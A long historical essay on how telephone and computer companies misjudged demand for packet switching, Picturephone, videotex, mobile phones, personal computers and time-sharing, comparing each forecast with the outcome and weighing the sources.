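Davies came to packet switching through time-sharing. In November 1965 he held a seminar in London with visitors from MIT, who complained about hour-long telephone calls that carried very little data. According to History of Computer Communications' *Donald Davies*, he wrote a short paper about a week later, concluding that a network could store and forward short messages without noticeable delay if its lines carried at least 10,000 bits a second. Baran later noted that Davies, who didn't know of his work, had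 chosen the same block length and line speed. Davies also invented the word "packet".

On December 8 he sent a proposal for a national data network to people at the Post Office, which then ran Britain's telephones. Their replies were polite but lukewarm. Some people said it was only message switching, which everybody understood, and others said nobody could build the switches.

Message switching was an older telegraph method in which each station stored a whole message before sending it on. On a line carrying 24,000 bits a second, a file of a million bits takes about 42 seconds, and with message switching, a short command from someone at a terminal has to wait behind the whole file. If the network splits the file into packets, the command can go after the next packet, about 0.04 seconds later. *UK role in Packet Switching*, a paper from Davies's laboratory, also credits small packets with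 improving the way traffic queues.

A public lecture by Davies in March 1966 drew at least 120 people rather than the usual 20 or 30. Most were from the Post Office and telecommunications manufacturers, and a few of the Post Office people became the core of the opposition to an experimental network. The opposition did not last, and *Internet History* lists an Experimental Packet Switched System among the Post Office's own projects by the time of an international conference in October 1972. The Post Office was perhaps six years late, and nobody yet had a commercial service.

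### The ARPANET offer

ARPA, the Pentagon agency that had paid for Project MAC, built the first large packet-switched network in the United States, the ARPANET. It linked four research sites at the end of 1969 and 18 by September 1971. Its manager, Larry Roberts, needed someone else to run it because ARPA had no legal authority to operate a communications service. According to History of Computer Communications' *Commercializing Arpanet 1972*, in 1971 he approached AT&T, which turned him down, and Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), which had built the network's switches but showed little interest.

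Roberts's own 1978 account is more limited. He wrote that ARPA asked whether AT&T wanted to take over "part of the ARPANET" and sell packet switching to the public. People tend to leave out "part" when they retell the story. Roberts's sentence was already an industry joke three years later, when eagle!wdr (1981) posted it to an online discussion group in *What if?* and asked for a moment of silence in honour of AT&T's foresight.

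Other participants remember the offer differently. Cerf (2019), in *New journal article on IMPs, modems and gateways*, wrote that as far as he knew, AT&T was asked to join the network, not to take it over, and declined. He had helped to study the ARPANET's future for ARPA in the early 1970s, but he began that work after the approach Roberts described. In the same email exchange, Alex McKenzie, a former BBN engineer, quoted a later interview with Roberts. Roberts said that AT&T's Washington office was excited because the ARPANET leased many lines from the company. A large committee then considered the matter but never replied, and he eventually learned that Bell Labs had found the network incompatible with "the plan".

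The nearest thing to a record from the time is a summary of a panel discussion on October 15, 1970, which the historian Fenwick McKelvey found in an archive and described in that exchange. According to the summary, AT&T found it unacceptable that data on the ARPANET passed through switching computers on other customers' premises, because a telephone company was responsible for the security of what it carried. This privacy concern was legitimate, but it doesn't fully explain a refusal, because AT&T could have moved the switches into its own buildings if it had owned the network. Baran had also proposed encrypting traffic both on each link and from end to end.

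The refusal cost AT&T little in the 1970s. ARPA had spent about $3.5 million on the ARPANET's switches in four years. The network was transferred in July 1975 to the DCA, which Baran had judged unfit to build one nine years earlier. BBN set up a company called Telenet to sell a similar service and hired Roberts to run it. GTE, the second-largest American telephone company, bought Telenet in 1979 for about $58 million, roughly what AT&T took in every day and a half in 1968. Another company with the same plan never raised enough money. AT&T missed something very valuable, but its managers would have had to look more than a decade ahead to see it in the accounts.

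### The forecast that data would fill the network

AT&T's managers expected computers to send a lot of data. In 1961 Frederick Kappel, then the company's president, said that within about 15 years machines might exchange more information than people did. By 1966 the Bell System, AT&T's group of telephone companies, was predicting that half of its traffic would be data. Original Magazines' *Ma Bell's New Future*, a dealer's description of the July 1969 issue of *Forbes*, reports that data brought in less than 10 percent of AT&T's revenue in 1968 and that the company thought the share could reach half by 1980. A dealer's description is weak evidence for the exact figures, but the projection is consistent with the other forecasts.

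AT&T's engineering records show why managers believed this. The *1969-70 Connection Survey* (1971), published in the Bell System's technical journal, reports that the number of data sets on the telephone network had grown by about 50 percent a year since 1959, and that more than 100,000 data terminals were connected by 1970. The mileage of voice channels had grown by about 19 percent a year.

Whether the forecast was right depends on how one converts speech into bits. Hough, Fratessa and colleagues (1970), in *A Study of Trends in the Demand for Information Transfer*, rejected what they called the popular view that data would reach half the volume of voice in the 1970s. They worked at the Stanford Research Institute, with help from staff at AT&T and Bell Labs and from Baran himself. They projected the greatest amount of traffic that the United States might reasonably want to send, in thousands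 of trillions of bits a year:

| | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Video | 5.6 | 90 | 2,300 |
| Data, telegraph and private wire | 0.38 | 3.5 | 30 |

On these figures, data would be less than a thousandth of voice in 1980. But Hough and colleagues counted a second of speech as 64,000 bits, the rate at which digital telephone equipment coded it. Others had used 40 bits, reasoning that this is enough for the words alone once redundancy is removed. Recalculated at 40 bits, the same table puts data at about 30 percent of voice in 1970, half in about 1974 and 112 percent in 1980. The popular forecast and its refutation could therefore rest on the same expectations about customers. The 64,000-bit figure is better for planning a network, which has to carry the voice as well as the words. It is also fairer, because the 40-bit figure removes redundancy from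 speech but not from data.

AT&T's forecasts were much too early when measured in bits on the network. Data overtook voice in the United States in about 2001 or 2002, some 40 years after Kappel's speech. The wait was about 2.7 times as long as he had forecast (a forecast ratio of 2.7). Revenue also fell short of the projection in *Forbes*. Americans spent about $5.5 billion on data communications in 1975, five times as much as in 1965, but still far less than the roughly $17 billion they had spent on voice in 1965.

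The company had foreseen heavy data traffic and expected to carry it as telephone calls and over leased lines. Bernard Strassburg, who oversaw telephone companies at the Federal Communications Commission, better understood what customers would do. By late 1966, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC and Computer Inquiry I 1966-1967*, he realised that they would want to connect terminals and computers over the telephone network in ways that AT&T was sure to resist.

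### Picturephone

The Picturephone fitted AT&T's existing business far better than packet switching did. It connected two people over a reserved circuit, the telephone company owned the equipment, and the customer paid extra. AT&T showed it to the public at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and began commercial service in Pittsburgh in 1970, at $160 a month for one set and half an hour of calls.

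According to AT&T's own later account, its executives were confident that a million videophones would be in use by 1980. The number in service peaked in the early 1970s at around 450, most of them in Chicago, and AT&T soon gave up on the service. It had forecast more than two thousand times as many sets as it ever had in use, a ratio of actual to forecast use of about 0.00045, or −3.3 on the logarithmic scale.

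Hough and colleagues shared the optimism. They thought videotelephone calls might well replace some voice calls, and they projected that video traffic of all kinds, including television, would grow by 35 percent a year and be 77 times as large as data traffic by 1990. They deliberately erred on the high side because they believed long-range forecasts were usually too low.

Their method made a failure almost impossible to predict. The videotelephone had no sales history, so they looked at how quickly six earlier inventions had grown in their first twenty years: the telephone, the telegraph, television, microwave relays, the car and the computer. All six had succeeded, so they could show how fast a new product might grow but not how likely it was to fail. Lists of bad predictions have the opposite selection bias, because they include only forecasts that turned out wrong.

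The early telephone also began with few people to call, but it grew quickly because it offered something customers could not otherwise get. A business that took a Picturephone already had a telephone, which could reach everybody and served most of the same purposes for a fraction of the price. Each video call also needed roughly as much digital capacity as a hundred voice calls, so AT&T could not easily make the service cheap.

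### Prestel, Viewtron and Minitel

Around 1980 telephone companies backed another new service, videotex, which showed pages of text from a central computer on a screen in the home. Its planners expected people to look up news, timetables, prices and telephone numbers.

The British Post Office opened Prestel to the public in 1979 and hoped that ordinary households would use it through their television sets. It never reached 100,000 subscribers. In the United States, the newspaper company Knight-Ridder launched Viewtron in Florida in 1983, with terminals built by AT&T that first sold for about $600. Viewtron closed in 1986 with around 20,000 subscribers, after losing about $50 million. Its users were keener to exchange messages with each other than Knight-Ridder's managers had expected.

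France's telephone administration did much better with Minitel, largely because it gave the terminals away. It had planned an electronic replacement for the printed telephone directory, but during an early trial in Strasbourg, users began to chat through a message function meant for getting help with the system. Commercial chat services followed, many of them erotic, and in the mid-1980s they made up a large share of the time people spent connected. By the early 1990s there were more than six million terminals.

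How far messaging outgrew information retrieval on Minitel depends on the measure, as it does with voice and data. The directory remained the most frequently called service, but people used it only briefly. Chat sessions were fewer but much longer, and users paid by the minute. The planners correctly predicted that people would look up telephone numbers, but they did not foresee chat, which brought in much of the money.

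Fierce Wireless' *E-commerce?* describes AT&T as ahead of its time with Viewtron, but says its mistake was to expect customers to value a closed system in which one company provided both the service and the terminal. Minitel doesn't fit that explanation neatly, because a state monopoly supplied its terminals but independent companies could offer services, and they created the chat services. The fact that the terminals were free probably mattered more than who supplied them or who ran the services.

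### The forecast of 900,000 mobile phones

The best-known error about mobile telephones was in the opposite direction. As the story is usually told, AT&T asked the consultancy McKinsey in the early 1980s how many Americans would have a mobile phone by 2000, and McKinsey answered 900,000. The actual number was about 109 million, a forecast ratio of about 120, or 2.1 on the logarithmic scale.

The story seems to go back to a survey of telecommunications in *The Economist* in October 1999, some 18 years after the supposed forecast. The survey lists McKinsey's reasons as heavy handsets, weak batteries, patchy coverage and high prices per minute, but it cites no report. In that version, the forecast of 900,000 phones was for the whole world, which had more than 700 million mobile subscribers in 2000, about 800 times as many. The forecast deserves the same caution as Watson's five computers, because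 its geographical scope changes between tellings and it has no published original.

AT&T lost its cellular business when it broke up in 1984 to settle an antitrust case, because the business went to the local telephone companies it gave up. This is a simpler explanation for its exit than the forecast, which *The Economist* also suggested had persuaded AT&T to leave the market. Still, AT&T paid more than $11 billion for the mobile operator McCaw in 1994 to return to the market, so its managers may well have undervalued what they were losing.

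If McKinsey did give those four reasons, its mistake was understandable. The reasons accurately described the phones of about 1980, but all four were problems that engineers could reduce over 20 years. It took no imagination to see that people would use the phones to talk to each other.

### Do carriers overvalue content?

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who worked at AT&T's research laboratory, thinks that errors like these go in the same direction. In *Content is Not King* (2001), he argued that connecting people had always mattered more than delivering content to them, and that email was still the internet's most important application. He pointed out that mobile customers had embraced text messages but shown little interest in WAP, an early way of reading web pages on a phone. In a longer study, *The history of communications and its implications for the Internet*, he looks for the same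 kind of pattern in postal services, the telegraph and the telephone, under monopolies and in competitive markets.

His main figures, which Network World reported from an early version of the paper, are that the American telephone business was worth about $256 billion in 1997, while consumers spent $133 billion on content. The comparison is skewed towards the telephone, because companies pay for a large part of telephone service and advertisers pay for much of the content that people watch and read for free. Industry commentators still expected content to bring in more. A later Network World column quotes another of the magazine's writers, Thomas Nolle, who thought that content revenue "could dwarf" the revenue from voice and the internet.

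Videotex supports Odlyzko's argument well, and so does the mobile phone, if the McKinsey story is true. The Picturephone doesn't, because it was a device for ordinary communication between two people, and AT&T overvalued it more than anything else in this period. Kappel's forecast doesn't fit either, because it was about machines exchanging data with each other.

Odlyzko's forecasts were less accurate than his history. He expected third-generation mobile networks to be used mainly for more voice calls, not for internet access, but mobile internet use became enormous. In a later talk, *Content versus connectivity and the persistent mirage of real-time streaming multimedia*, he predicted that real-time streaming would not dominate. Video now makes up most internet traffic. The streaming prediction is partly defensible, because streaming services usually send a film in chunks before the viewer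 sees them, which is closer to downloading a file than to a live broadcast.

A better defence is that traffic does not measure value. A text message of 160 characters contains 1,120 bits, as much as about a fiftieth of a second of digital speech. A seven-gigabyte film contains as many bits as 50 million such messages, but nobody would pay as much for the film as for the messages. Video can make up most of a network's traffic even if people care more about hearing from each other. The growth of streaming therefore shows that Odlyzko's forecast about traffic was wrong, but not that he was wrong about what customers will pay for.

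## What did DEC, Xerox and IBM expect of the personal computer?

A personal computer has its own processor on the user's desk, so it doesn't need a line to a distant machine. Microprocessors, which put a whole processor on one chip, made such computers cheap in the mid-1970s. Small firms sold them first. The Altair kit came out in early 1975, and the Apple II, Tandy's TRS-80 and the Commodore PET followed in 1977. Yet DEC, Xerox and IBM had all built single-user computers before the Apple II existed.

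### DEC's refusals

In May 1974, DEC's advanced development group showed two prototype personal computers to the company's operations committee. Ahl (1984), in *Digital*, reports that the committee was divided and left the decision to Ken Olsen. Olsen couldn't see why a person would want his own computer when he could easily use a PDP-10, DEC's large time-sharing machine. About three years later another group at DEC built a prototype, and management rejected it too.

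Ahl had wanted to sell the 1974 machine, so he is not a neutral witness. In *Fire In The Valley*, which also relies on his memory, Olsen objected to a home computer instead. The two versions imply different mistakes. If Olsen doubted only that people wanted computers at home, he could still have sold small ones to offices, but if he thought a terminal was just as good, he had no reason to sell them anywhere.

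Other evidence from DEC fits the version about terminals better. Olsen's brother Stan, who co-founded DEC, said in the interview *Stanley Olsen* (1990) that home computers "didn't have much meaning" at the time. To him, a personal computer was one that a single person in an organisation had to himself, and DEC had sold those for years. *We Had a Dream of Interactive Computing* (Spicer, 2011) quotes Ken Olsen calling interactive computing exciting and fun. DEC's managers therefore understood that people wanted to work directly with a computer, which IBM's had missed in 1964, but they underestimated how much people would want one they didn't have to share.

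Some people inside DEC disagreed. In a 1970s memo, now in the archive of the Computer History Museum (2024), a DEC employee asks to get involved in a project that Ken Bowles of the University of California, San Diego, had proposed. Bowles had approached the employee directly because DEC's sales and marketing staff had not responded to him.

### Three incompatible computers

DEC finally announced three personal computers on May 10, 1982. Seltzer's article in the company newspaper, *DEC Introduces Personal Computers* (1982), quotes Olsen as calling them DEC's most exciting products to date and predicting that they would profoundly affect how people used computers. If he also told *Business Week* in 1983 that the personal computer would fail in business, he had either changed his mind or meant other companies' machines, which didn't let people share files.

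The three machines could not run each other's programs. The Professional, which started at $8,500, was based on DEC's PDP-11 minicomputer. The DECmate II, at around $4,500, was a word processor based on the older PDP-8, and Ahl thought it looked uncannily like one of the 1974 prototypes. The Rainbow 100, which started at $3,500, was a new design that ran CP/M and MS-DOS, the two main operating systems for small business computers.

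According to Ahl, Olsen had industrial customers in mind and expected the Professional to sell best. It came out with very little software and failed, and the Rainbow, the cheapest of the three, became the best seller. The manager of the Professional series recalled in a comment on *marketing or engineering decmate* (2021) that Olsen loved power supplies and had little interest in software.

The Rainbow ran MS-DOS, as the IBM PC did, but many PC programs failed on it. For speed, those programs bypassed the operating system and wrote text straight into the PC's display memory, and the Rainbow's display memory worked differently. Software companies had to convert their products, and Ahl says that many put this off because DEC was so cumbersome to deal with. DEC also assigned each of its three computers to a different kind of dealer but advertised them together, without telling customers where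 to buy each one.

An analyst estimated that DEC made 35,000 personal computers in one quarter of 1983 and shipped 19,000. If DEC made as many as it expected to sell, then after refusing for eight years to make personal computers, it overestimated demand for its own. Its forecast ratio for the quarter would be 0.54, or −0.27 on the logarithmic scale. Olsen disclosed sales of 69,000 for the first nine months of 1983. Trifunovic's *When the IBM PC Came to Town* puts IBM's sales late that year at 45,000 a month, and at that rate IBM sold as many in less than seven weeks.

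Olsen told Ahl's magazine that the first round of personal computers didn't matter much and that the major contest would be over 32-bit machines, which handle data in larger pieces. Personal computers did move to 32 bits later in the decade. But Intel designed its 32-bit processor to run the programs people had already bought for the IBM PC, which gave the winners of the first round a large advantage in the second.

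### The Alto and the Star

Xerox made photocopiers, and its managers worried about what would happen to the business if offices used less paper. In 1970 the company opened the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), whose researchers had the Alto working by 1973. The Alto was a computer for one person, with a mouse and a screen shaped like a sheet of paper. A network called Ethernet linked the Altos to each other and to a laser printer.

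The Alto's screen had 606 × 808 dots, each controlled by one bit of memory, so a full picture took about 61,000 bytes, nearly half of the standard machine's 128 kilobytes. This was an extravagant use of memory in 1973, but it let programs show any typeface or drawing much as it would look on paper. People at PARC used their Altos to write reports, draw diagrams, program and exchange email. Xerox built between 1,500 and 2,000 of them and kept most for its own staff.

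Xerox's managers expected offices to use computers for producing documents. In the second half of the 1970s they considered selling a version of the Alto, but preferred the Xerox 850, a word processor with a screen from the company's Dallas division. Word processors were machines for typists, so the choice implied that managers and professionals would go on having their documents typed for them.

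Xerox did develop a later machine, the Star, for professionals. According to the *Chronology of Personal Computers*, David Liddle, the head of Xerox's Systems Development Division, received instructions to introduce it in February 1980. Xerox announced it in April 1981. Its screen showed a picture of a desktop with folders, an in-tray and documents, and users printed a document by moving it to a picture of a printer.

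One Star workstation cost about $16,600, but it depended on other machines on the network to store shared files and to print. A working installation for a small office cost $50,000 to $100,000. IBM's company history page *personal computer* gives $1,565 for the basic IBM PC and nearly $3,000 more for a display, two disk drives and a printer. An office could have bought 10 to 22 complete PCs for the price of a Star installation. A manager could also buy a single PC to try it out, whereas the Star was much less useful without the rest of the system.

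Xerox sold about 25,000 Stars. Its managers certainly hoped for more, but nobody can calculate a forecast ratio without a reliable figure for the sales they expected. Their expectations about use were much more accurate than the sales suggest. Within about fifteen years, ordinary office workers were writing their own documents on screens with icons, sending email and sharing printers. But the first version of the Star had no spreadsheet, the program that was already persuading businesses to buy much cruder computers.

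### What VisiCalc did

Dan Bricklin, a student at Harvard Business School, thought of the electronic spreadsheet in 1978 and wrote VisiCalc with Bob Frankston. It went on sale for the Apple II in 1979. The screen shows part of a grid with lettered columns and numbered rows, and each cell holds a label, a number or a formula that refers to other cells. Suppose a shopkeeper wants to know whether to cut the price of a product from $50 to $45. Each unit costs $20 to buy, and the shop costs $3,000 a month to run:

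| Cell | What the user types | Result at $50 | Result at $45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1, price | 50, later 45 | 50 | 45 |
| B2, units sold | 200, later 260 | 200 | 260 |
| B3, revenue | +B1*B2 | 10,000 | 11,700 |
| B4, costs | 3000+(20*B2) | 7,000 | 8,200 |
| B5, profit | +B3-B4 | 3,000 | 3,500 |

The shopkeeper types the three formulas once. When the price or the number of units changes, VisiCalc works through the grid from the top left and recalculates every formula. The shopkeeper can try other sales figures and find that the price cut pays only if the shop sells more than 240 units. The Replicate command copies the formulas into the next column for another month and changes B1 to C1, B2 to C2 and so on, so a plan for a whole year takes little more typing than a plan for one month.

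None of this arithmetic was new. Large companies already ran financial models on mainframes or time-sharing services, but a specialist usually had to set up the model, and a manager who wanted to change an assumption had to ask someone else. The established firms planned for scientists who calculated, typists who prepared documents and specialists who ran the company's models, but not for a manager who built a small model alone, changed it twenty times in an afternoon and threw it away. Accountants did this with pencil and paper, so it didn't look like a use for a computer. PARC's researchers missed it too, perhaps because they rarely needed to prepare budgets.

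Olsen could have replied that a PDP-10 could run a spreadsheet for someone at a terminal. Over a telephone line, this would have been painfully slow. Many terminals of the 1970s received 30 characters a second, so redrawing a screen the size of the Apple II's, with 24 lines of 40 characters, would have taken 32 seconds. A terminal wired directly to a computer in the same building could do it in about one second. Sharing one machine was therefore a reasonable alternative for DEC's typical customers, provided that somebody had written the program and not too many people wanted to recalculate at once. But an Apple II cost so little that a manager could often buy one without asking the computer department.

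### How many PCs did IBM expect to sell?

IBM seriously underestimated demand for its Personal Computer, which it announced on August 12, 1981. Writers disagree about how low its forecast was. The figures they give include 1,000 machines in six months, 25,000 in all, and 241,683 over five years.

*IBM PC introduced, August 12, 1981* (2026) gives both the first and the second figure without a source. Trifunovic repeats the first and cites an earlier post on the same blog, which credits it to unnamed analysts of the early 1980s, so it can't be traced further. The first figure is also hard to believe. ComputerLand, one of the chains signed up to sell the PC, had more than 190 shops, so 1,000 machines in half a year would have been about five per shop. Libes (1983), in *Market Share for the PC*, passed on an estimate that a tenth of all the PCs sold had gone to IBM's own employees. With sales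 of almost 200,000 in the first full year, that would be nearly 20,000 machines.

The 25,000 figure may have come from sales of an earlier IBM computer. IT World Canada reports that IBM's best-selling computer before the PC had sold 25,000 units. Someone could easily have turned that record into a forecast for the PC, much as a story about a single sales trip became Watson's supposed prediction of a world market for five computers. This is a guess, but no better origin for the number is known.

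The third figure has better support. Bradley (1990), an engineer on the original PC team, wrote in *Byte* magazine that IBM first estimated it would sell about 250,000 PCs over five years. Popular histories often give the exact number 241,683, which is consistent with this. That number looks like the sum of many smaller estimates in a business plan, and its precision isn't evidence that anyone was confident in it. Other accounts give similar numbers over different periods. IT World Canada reports 250,000 over three years, and an industry analyst who began covering IBM in 1981 recalled in MacSurfer (2016) a plan for around 200,000 over the product's entire life.

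*The IBM PC, Part 1* (2026), which draws on Paul Carroll's 1993 book about IBM, gives a more flattering account. The team predicted a million sales in three years, but corporate planners didn't believe it and cut the figure to 200,000. IBM then sold about a million. Bradley's article casts some doubt on this account, since he wrote that when development began, "we didn't appreciate the potential of the product." The team may have become more optimistic as the launch approached, or people may have misremembered the forecast to match the outcome.

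The ratios depend heavily on the choice of forecast. IBM sold about 3.3 million of the original model before discontinuing it in April 1987, which at a steady rate would be about 2.9 million in five years:

| Forecast | Period | Actual sales | Forecast ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | six months | 60,000 | 60 | 1.78 |
| 25,000 | whole life | 3.3 million | 132 | 2.12 |
| 241,683 | five years | about 2.9 million | 12 | 1.08 |
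| 200,000 (planners) | three years | about 1 million | 5 | 0.70 |
| 1 million (team) | three years | about 1 million | 1 | 0 |

The 60,000 in the first row is doubtful. *The IBM PC, Part 1*, an older essay with the same title as the 2026 article, puts sales in the last months of 1981 at 13,500, while Living Computers' *IBM Personal Computer* says 50,000. The lower number fits better with *Popcorn and Peanuts* (2013), which gives about 150,000 for the whole first year.

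The best estimate is that IBM's sales forecast was too low by a factor of about 12, although counting later models such as the XT and AT would more than double that factor. IBM probably underestimated early demand by even more, because the planners' low target limited how many machines it could supply, and therefore sell, in late 1981.

### Why the PC sold well anyway

Without a change of method, IBM's personal computer would probably have cost more and taken longer to develop, judging by the company's earlier small computers. The 5100 of 1975, a portable machine for scientists and engineers, started at about $9,000. The Datamaster, an office computer that IBM began developing in 1978, cost almost $10,000 with a printer. Bradley wrote that its engineers lost nearly a year when IBM made them match the Datamaster's version of the BASIC programming language to that of a larger computer.

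In July 1980 Bill Lowe, an executive at IBM's office in Boca Raton, Florida, told senior management that the company could not produce a personal computer because of its culture. According to the 2026 article, Frank Cary, IBM's chief executive, then gave Lowe an independent business unit that reported directly to Cary. Lowe had a month to write a proposal and a year to bring the machine to market. Lowe soon moved to another job, and Don Estridge, who had owned an Apple II since 1977, took over.

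An internal study had found that buying the parts through IBM's normal channels would cost more than the computer's target retail price. Estridge's team therefore bought most of them from other companies, including processors from Intel, disk drives from Tandon and printers from Epson. Microsoft supplied BASIC and the operating system. IBM also sold the PC through ordinary computer shops. Estridge's unit later lost its independence in a conflict with the rest of IBM, but by then the PC was well established.

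These arrangements made the low forecast less harmful. A company that has designed its own chips for 250,000 machines may take years to expand production, but one that buys standard parts can order more. IBM also revised its figures often. *Popcorn and Peanuts* describes how IBM asked dealers every quarter what they expected to buy in the next quarter and the three after that.

IBM's team predicted how people would use the PC much better than it predicted sales, partly because it could already see what people did with similar machines. IBM (1981) announced the PC as a computer for business, school and home. At launch, IBM arranged to offer the spreadsheet VisiCalc, which had been on sale for nearly two years, and a word processor called EasyWriter.

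The team did make some mistakes about how people would use the PC. It expected them to run it at home with a television and a cassette recorder, so it included a cassette port and sold a version without disk drives. Bradley reports that computers with disks far outsold those without, and that almost everyone who bought a cassette system later upgraded. Home use was common, but home users wanted a better computer than the team had expected. IBM estimated that they made more than half of the purchases in shops.

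The engineers also set aside too few addresses for expansion cards, because they didn't foresee how many kinds other companies would make. They limited programs to 640 of the 1,024 kilobytes of memory the processor could address, reserving three blocks of 128 kilobytes for permanent software, the display and expansion cards. That limit seemed generous when a typical machine had 64 kilobytes, but within a few years it was a nuisance to people with large spreadsheets.

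IBM had published the PC's technical details so that other companies could write programs and build cards for it, which meant IBM didn't have to predict the best uses itself. Lotus 1-2-3, a spreadsheet from a new company, came out in January 1983 and took full advantage of the PC's memory, while VisiCalc's publisher had done little more than convert its existing program. Lotus soon replaced VisiCalc as businesses' main reason to buy a PC. IBM had backed VisiCalc at launch, but it gained from the switch because people who wanted Lotus needed an IBM PC or, increasingly, a competitor's compatible machine.

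## Did the people who built the new systems forecast their uses any better?

IBM's PC team could watch what people already did with small computers. The builders of time-sharing systems and the ARPANET had fewer examples to learn from, but they wanted their systems to succeed, and several wrote down how they expected people to use them. If these builders misjudged the uses about as badly as IBM and AT&T did, being an established firm can't be the main cause of such errors.

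### The computer utility

John McCarthy, whose 1959 memo had proposed time-sharing at MIT, suggested in a lecture there in 1961 that a public utility might one day supply computing. Under this idea, which became known as the computer utility, companies would sell computing from central machines over wires, like electricity. *The Computers of Tomorrow* (Greenberger, 1964) explained it to readers of *The Atlantic*. Greenberger, who taught at MIT's school of management, noted that three cents would keep a large light bulb burning all night or buy about 30,000 additions.

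Greenberger thought the business of supplying computing would suit very large firms. A supplier cannot store computing, so it needs enough machinery for the busiest hour, and it must also write elaborate programs to run the service. He expected one or two very large firms to dominate if private companies supplied it. He admitted that in the experiments of the time, the overhead of switching between users could make computing several times as expensive, but he expected better machines to fix this.

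Economies of scale made the case look strong. A rule of thumb known as Grosch's law held that a computer's power rises with the square of its cost, so a machine that costs twice as much does four times the work. Suppose ten firms each own a computer that costs $100,000 a year. A single machine with ten times the power costs only √10, or about 3.16, times as much:

- The shared machine costs $316,000 a year, or $31,600 for each firm.
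- Each firm has $68,400 a year left to spend on telephone lines, terminals and the overhead of sharing.

If a small computer costing $2,000 a year is good enough for the job, sharing a large one saves at most $1,368 a year, or $114 a month, even if Grosch's law still holds. *GE's '67 Time-Sharing Gains* (Connolly, 1968) reports that General Electric's customers paid $80 to $150 a month just to rent a teleprinter. Cheap small machines could therefore replace the computer utility even if the arithmetic behind it was right. Grosch's law eventually failed as well, because mass production made calculations cheaper on a microprocessor than on a mainframe.

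GE charged $10 per hour at the terminal and four cents per second of computer time. Someone who used 20 hours and 600 seconds a month would have paid about $3,900 a year, including the teleprinter but not telephone or storage charges. A complete IBM PC cost about $4,500 in 1981, when a dollar bought much less.

Long-distance line charges held back time-sharing. GE avoided them by putting computers near its customers, who could reach one with a local call from 61 metropolitan areas. But in doing so it gave up much of the economy of scale. Only two of the 31 computers in its American service in early 1968 were large.

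The management writer Peter Drucker went further than Greenberger. Infostory's *Peter Drucker on Managing Moron Computers and the Information Utility (1967)* (2016) quotes his prediction that in 20 years a typical large company would be about as likely to own a computer as to own a steam-generating plant. By 1987 large companies owned more computers than ever. They started renting computing on a large scale after Amazon began selling it in 2006, but employees still used their own computers to reach the rented machines.

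Greenberger forecast that, barring unforeseen obstacles, an interactive computer service might be as common by 2000 as the telephone. In that year, roughly four in ten American households had internet access and more than nine in ten had a telephone. He was somewhat early, and he was much less accurate about who would own the machines than about what people would do with them. Many of the uses he named did arrive, including instant credit checks when a customer pays by card, shopping from a terminal at home, and automated stock trading.

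### General Electric's 75 percent

GE was an old company but a minor computer maker, and it bet on time-sharing before IBM did. Its commercial service grew out of a system that students and professors had written at Dartmouth College. According to History of Computer Communications, GE projected in the mid-1960s that 75 percent of all computers would support time-sharing by 1970. That was almost certainly much too high, and IBM's forecast of 30 percent was probably closer. No count for 1970 is available, but IBM took 74 percent of the computer market in 1967 and had designed only one System/360 model for time-sharing.

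Later accounts mix up the dates of market figures from these years. The same history says that *Business Week* expected time-sharing to grow to $2.5 billion in five years from $20 million in 1968, but it cites a magazine article from November 1966, which can't have reported sales for 1968. Connolly quotes a GE manager who put the American market at about $100 million in early 1968, a quarter or more of it GE's. Iron Age's *Time Sharing* (1968) calls the industry "brand new two years ago". The $20 million is therefore probably the figure for 1966. The error matters because reaching $2.5 billion in five years would require sales to grow 163 percent a year from $20 million, but 90 percent a year from $100 million.

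*The Rise and Fall of the General Electric Corporation Computer Department* (Lee, 1995) makes a larger mistake in the other direction by describing GE's time-sharing as a multibillion-dollar business by the mid-1960s. In early 1968, GE's time-sharing sales were running at $25 million to $30 million a year.

Lee is more useful on the arguments inside General Electric (GE). In December 1962 Bob Johnson, an engineer, told GE's top management that in ten years half the computers it made would be communicating with each other by telephone. Ralph Cordiner, who ran GE, asked him on what basis he made "such a preposterous statement". Johnson told this story at a reunion in 1994, so the quoted wording may not be exact.

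Cordiner's successor, Fred Borch, changed his mind when he used the system. A financial analyst had produced new figures for him within about 20 minutes, and Borch came to see how. He planned to stay 20 minutes but was still trying out assumptions after half an hour. About a week later, the time-sharing group began to receive new equipment. By 1969, GE's managers expected corporate planning to take up a third to a half of all American computer power by the late 1970s. They saw the appeal of testing one assumption after another, which later sold VisiCalc, but they greatly overestimated how much of the country's computer power planning would use and expected people to do it on a central machine.

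GE sold its computer-making business to Honeywell in 1970 because a new line of computers to challenge IBM would have cost $500 million to $1 billion, and a committee of three vice-presidents preferred to spend the money on nuclear power and jet engines. The sale wasn't a judgment on time-sharing, since GE kept its American and Canadian time-sharing service, reportedly turning down as much as $200 million for it. *History of Computer Communications* says the service had not made a profit by then, whereas Lee calls it extremely profitable for over two decades. Both could be roughly right if the profits came after 1970. *Economic Perspectives on the History of the Computer Time-Sharing Industry, 1965-1985* (Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz, 2008) concludes that time-sharing remained a major part of the computer services industry until the early 1980s, when the personal computer began to make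 it obsolete.

In *Reminiscences on the history of time sharing* (1983), McCarthy admitted that he had badly underestimated how much computer capacity time-sharing would need. He also recalled a time-sharing project at Massachusetts General Hospital that failed mainly because the project was premature, and partly because the computer was inadequate and had too few programs.

### What the ARPANET's planners expected

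ARPA's researchers worked on many different computers, some of them unique, and a program written for one would not run on another. Hardy (1996), in *The Evolution of ARPANET email*, quotes Larry Roberts, the ARPANET project's manager, as saying that everything he had done on his own machine was useless to the rest of the world. With a network, a researcher could run a program on the distant computer it was written for. *The ARPA Network*, an early description of the project, says that sharing hardware would probably be the first activity. As late as July 1972, Kahn (1972), in *Resource Sharing Computer Communication Networks*, gave the purpose as sharing databases, programs and hardware.

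Roberts expected most communication on the ARPANET to be between computers, with a program on one machine calling on another when it needed extra processing or special software. According to *Early Surprises*, in History of Computer Communications, most people instead used the network to connect a terminal to a distant computer. Others used the ARPANET's local switch just to move between computers in their own building, so their data never entered the long-distance lines. In August 1971, BBN, which built the switches, delivered a new version that let up to 63 terminals connect without a local computer.

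Roberts's forecast was only partly wrong, because people who logged in to a distant machine were sharing its resources, though in a simpler way than he had imagined.

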